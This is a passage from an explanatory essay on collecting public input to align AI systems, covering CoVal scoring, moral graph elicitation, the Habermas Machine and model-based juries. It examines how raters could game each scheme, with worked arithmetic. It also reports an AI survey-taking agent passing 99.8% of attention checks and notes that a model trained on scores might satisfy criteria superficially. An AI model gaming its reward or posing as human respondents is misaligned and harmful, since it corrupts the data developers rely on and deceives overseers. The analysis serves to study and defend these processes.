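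The criteria often conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the response to avoid religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The full dataset includes both views. A shorter version includes at most four highly rated criteria per request, all compatible with one another, so it tends to reflect the dominant view.

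To score a response with the full dataset, the researchers add up the contributions of all the criteria it meets. If n people rated a criterion and their average rating was m, it contributes

m × n^(1/4).

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only slightly. The researchers then divide the total by the highest score a response could get.

They tested the scores on 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants. Each person ranked three responses to each of up to 20 requests from a set of 140. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

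A low figure is partly unavoidable because people disagree. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, no single score can predict more than 60% of their choices. The scores predicted the combined ranking of everyone who judged a request better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. They were also more reliable when two scores were far apart. CoVal therefore seems to capture something about what the group wanted, but would be a poor guide to what any one member wanted.

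### When extreme ratings would pay

CoVal averages ratings, so a participant who cared about the scores would have had a reason to exaggerate. An extreme rating would have moved the average toward the result she wanted, as it did for the three people choosing a caution setting.

The criteria that participants write themselves are even easier to exploit. Only the participant who wrote such a criterion rates it, so n is 1 and her rating is the average. If she rates it 10, it contributes 10. That is as much as a criterion that 16 people rate at an average of 5, because the fourth root of 16 is 2 and 2 × 5 is 10.

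Suppose a user asks about a drug dose, and there are two possible responses. The first gives the dose with a warning and meets a criterion that 16 people, including a participant called Rosa, rate at 5 on average. The second refers the user to a pharmacist and meets a criterion that Rosa wrote. She cares only a little, and her honest ratings would be −2 for the first criterion and 3 for her own.

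| Rosa's ratings | Score for giving the dose | Score for referring the user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (−2 and 3) | 10 | 3 |
| Extreme (−10 and 10) | 9 | 10 |

Rosa reverses the result against 15 other people by using the ends of the scale. If she wrote her criterion twice in different words, and both versions stayed in the full dataset, she would win 20 to 9. The shorter version of CoVal merges criteria that repeat the same idea, which would stop this duplication. But its selection also favors criteria with high average ratings, so a criterion with a single rating of 10 could still beat a popular one unless the people who reviewed the list noticed.

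Raters in the study had little reason to do any of this. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and they used it to compare existing models. They warn that a model trained to raise its score might satisfy the criteria superficially, for example by writing long responses that touch on every criterion. Raters who knew that a developer was training on the scores would similarly have a reason to choose ratings for their effect on the model.

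### Asking which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) objects that exercises like Anthropic's don't collect values at all. In 2023, the public supported statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". People may agree with such statements for quite different reasons, and the statements don't specify what a model should do when they conflict.

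Moral graph elicitation treats a value as something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but she values a place where they can talk intimately.

The researchers tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed participants about three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. It then summarised what mattered to each participant on a "values card". One card might be about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another about helping her find people with more life experience. Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. The votes form a graph, with arrows from each value to those that participants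 considered wiser.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people experts. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so they don't know how it would have changed one.

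An interview makes it harder to submit a slogan, because the chatbot asks what lies behind it. But a determined campaigner could invent a suitable story and then vote against every card that might lead to advice she opposed. The 89% figure doesn't measure how many people did this because, as with the voters in Inclusive.AI, people can find a process fair whether or not they were honest in it.

Klingefjord and colleagues list six criteria for a good method, one of which is that a third party with plenty of resources should find it hard to influence. They point out that such a party could bribe the raters behind RLHF, or sway them indirectly by changing the political climate.

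### Group statements and artificial juries

Other systems use AI to combine people's views into a single text or decision. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the machine revises it. In UK tests, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

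The machine was built for political questions, but a developer could use it to draft a rule for a chatbot. A group member who expected a compromise might then overstate her opinion to move the rule towards what she really wants. The machine relies on what people write, so it cannot detect that she would have accepted less than she asked for.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes using learned models of people as a permanent jury. Each participant compares some responses, and software estimates from her choices how much weight she gives to a few shared concerns. Those weights define the juror that represents her. For each response, the AI system produces several candidates, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks one. The developer can add new jurors as society's values change, without retraining the whole system.

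Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with invented weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority. The estimated jurors put 86% to 91% of pairs of responses in the same order as the simulated people they represented. Four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases when the jury came from one century, but in only one of three cases when it came from all three centuries. The choice of voting rule may therefore matter most for a deeply divided society.

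The jury gives some protection against exaggeration. Jurors submit only rankings, so multiplying all of a person's weights by ten changes nothing. She could still shift the balance between her weights by answering the comparisons falsely, for example by pretending to care only about caution. Her juror would then vote for caution on every later question, even where she would have preferred a detailed answer. This would deter many people, but not someone who cares about a single issue.

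### Newer exercises

In two research projects from the second half of 2026, participants answered questions about life-and-death choices. Those in the heart transplant study described earlier, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, came from academic communities. Once the software had learned a person's values, that person answered ten more random questions to test its predictions. This check would detect careless answers but not consistent lying. The researchers also excluded people who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so the results represent only people patient enough to finish.

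*AllotNet* (2026) describes Allot, an anonymous exercise of about 40 minutes in which people work through 27 dilemmas about humanitarian aid. They can choose a recipient and, in some cases, split the budget or refuse everyone. They can also skip a dilemma if they give a reason. The answers are meant to train a model that helps allocate aid, but so far the researchers have tested that model only on a synthetic population. Participants answer from a role the study assigns them, so it may be hard to tell their own values from their idea of what the role requires.

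Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for a more ambitious approach, with community assemblies and global citizens' deliberation on how to govern AI. In September 2026 it was still working out how the community assemblies should run.

### The choices developers make first

*Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) argues that developers shape the result of public-input exercises before anyone votes. They decide which features of a problem to ask about, whom to ask and how to frame the questions.

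All three choices appear in the exercises above. In 2023 the organisers wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think this made little difference, since participants soon added many more. But the organisers removed about three-quarters of the statements, and based the number of ideas they kept on the length of Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI chose requests that related to parts of its Model Spec where it thought values could reasonably differ, which left participants little chance to question the other parts. It also excluded people who couldn't read English, although it let participants write their explanations in their native language.

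*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) makes a related complaint, that communities may be able to challenge an AI system's outputs but not the categories behind them. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't give this kind of advice at all can't express that in a rating from −10 to 10 unless she writes her own criterion and it isn't removed during the cleaning.

Developers acknowledge some of their own influence. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic on developers' "outsized role" in choosing principles, and notes that OpenAI, in its original paper on RLHF for language models, said its model reflected the preferences of its own researchers and raters. A reward for honesty could make people answer truthfully, but it would not reduce the developer's role, because the developer would still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

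### Is dishonesty a problem yet?

Dishonesty probably matters little at present. Each exercise involved hundreds of people or more, and the developer made the final decisions, so a participant had almost no chance of changing how a released model behaves. Survey companies or researchers chose most of the participants, which made it hard for a campaign to enroll its members. The Swiss survey on citizenship also suggests that many people tell the truth when they have little to gain from lying.

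Unstable answers may be a bigger problem than dishonest ones for now. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that researchers usually survey people about their moral preferences only once, so they can't tell whether someone would answer the same way next week. An unrepresentative sample or a badly worded criterion would also have been enough to make the result of any of the developers' exercises misleading, even if every participant answered honestly.

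This reassurance depends on the exercises having little influence, and their organisers hope they will have more. Companies, churches and political campaigns would all have reason to tell their supporters how to answer if a developer promised to adopt whatever the public chose. The experiments in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI system fairness suggest that some participants would adjust their answers without being told to. Organisers might also have to open the process to everyone for the public to regard the result as legitimate, which would make it harder to keep campaigns out.

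AI systems can now pose as the supporters as well. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he had built to take surveys passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless or automated respondents. Survey companies recruit mostly from people who have signed up online. If some of those sign-ups are fake, choosing respondents at random from the companies' lists doesn't protect against them.

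A few fake respondents could do a lot of damage under the scoring rules described above. If 16 real people rate a CoVal criterion at 5 on average and four fake ones rate it −10, the average falls to 2 and the criterion's contribution drops from 10 to about 4. Under the 2023 method, the software might classify a large enough block of fakes that voted alike as a third opinion group. The score multiplies the groups' levels of support, which was meant to protect minorities, so the fakes could then keep out almost any statement by never agreeing with it.

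Some researchers want AI systems to vote openly on people's behalf. *Generative AI voting* (2024) used the personal traits of 505 voters to build AI stand-ins and compared their choices in a vote on which of 33 local projects to fund. It argues that fair ways of combining votes can withstand the stand-ins' biases and inconsistencies. But a stand-in that tries to copy a real voter makes errors by accident, whereas whoever runs an impostor can choose its errors and change them when the organisers change the voting rule.
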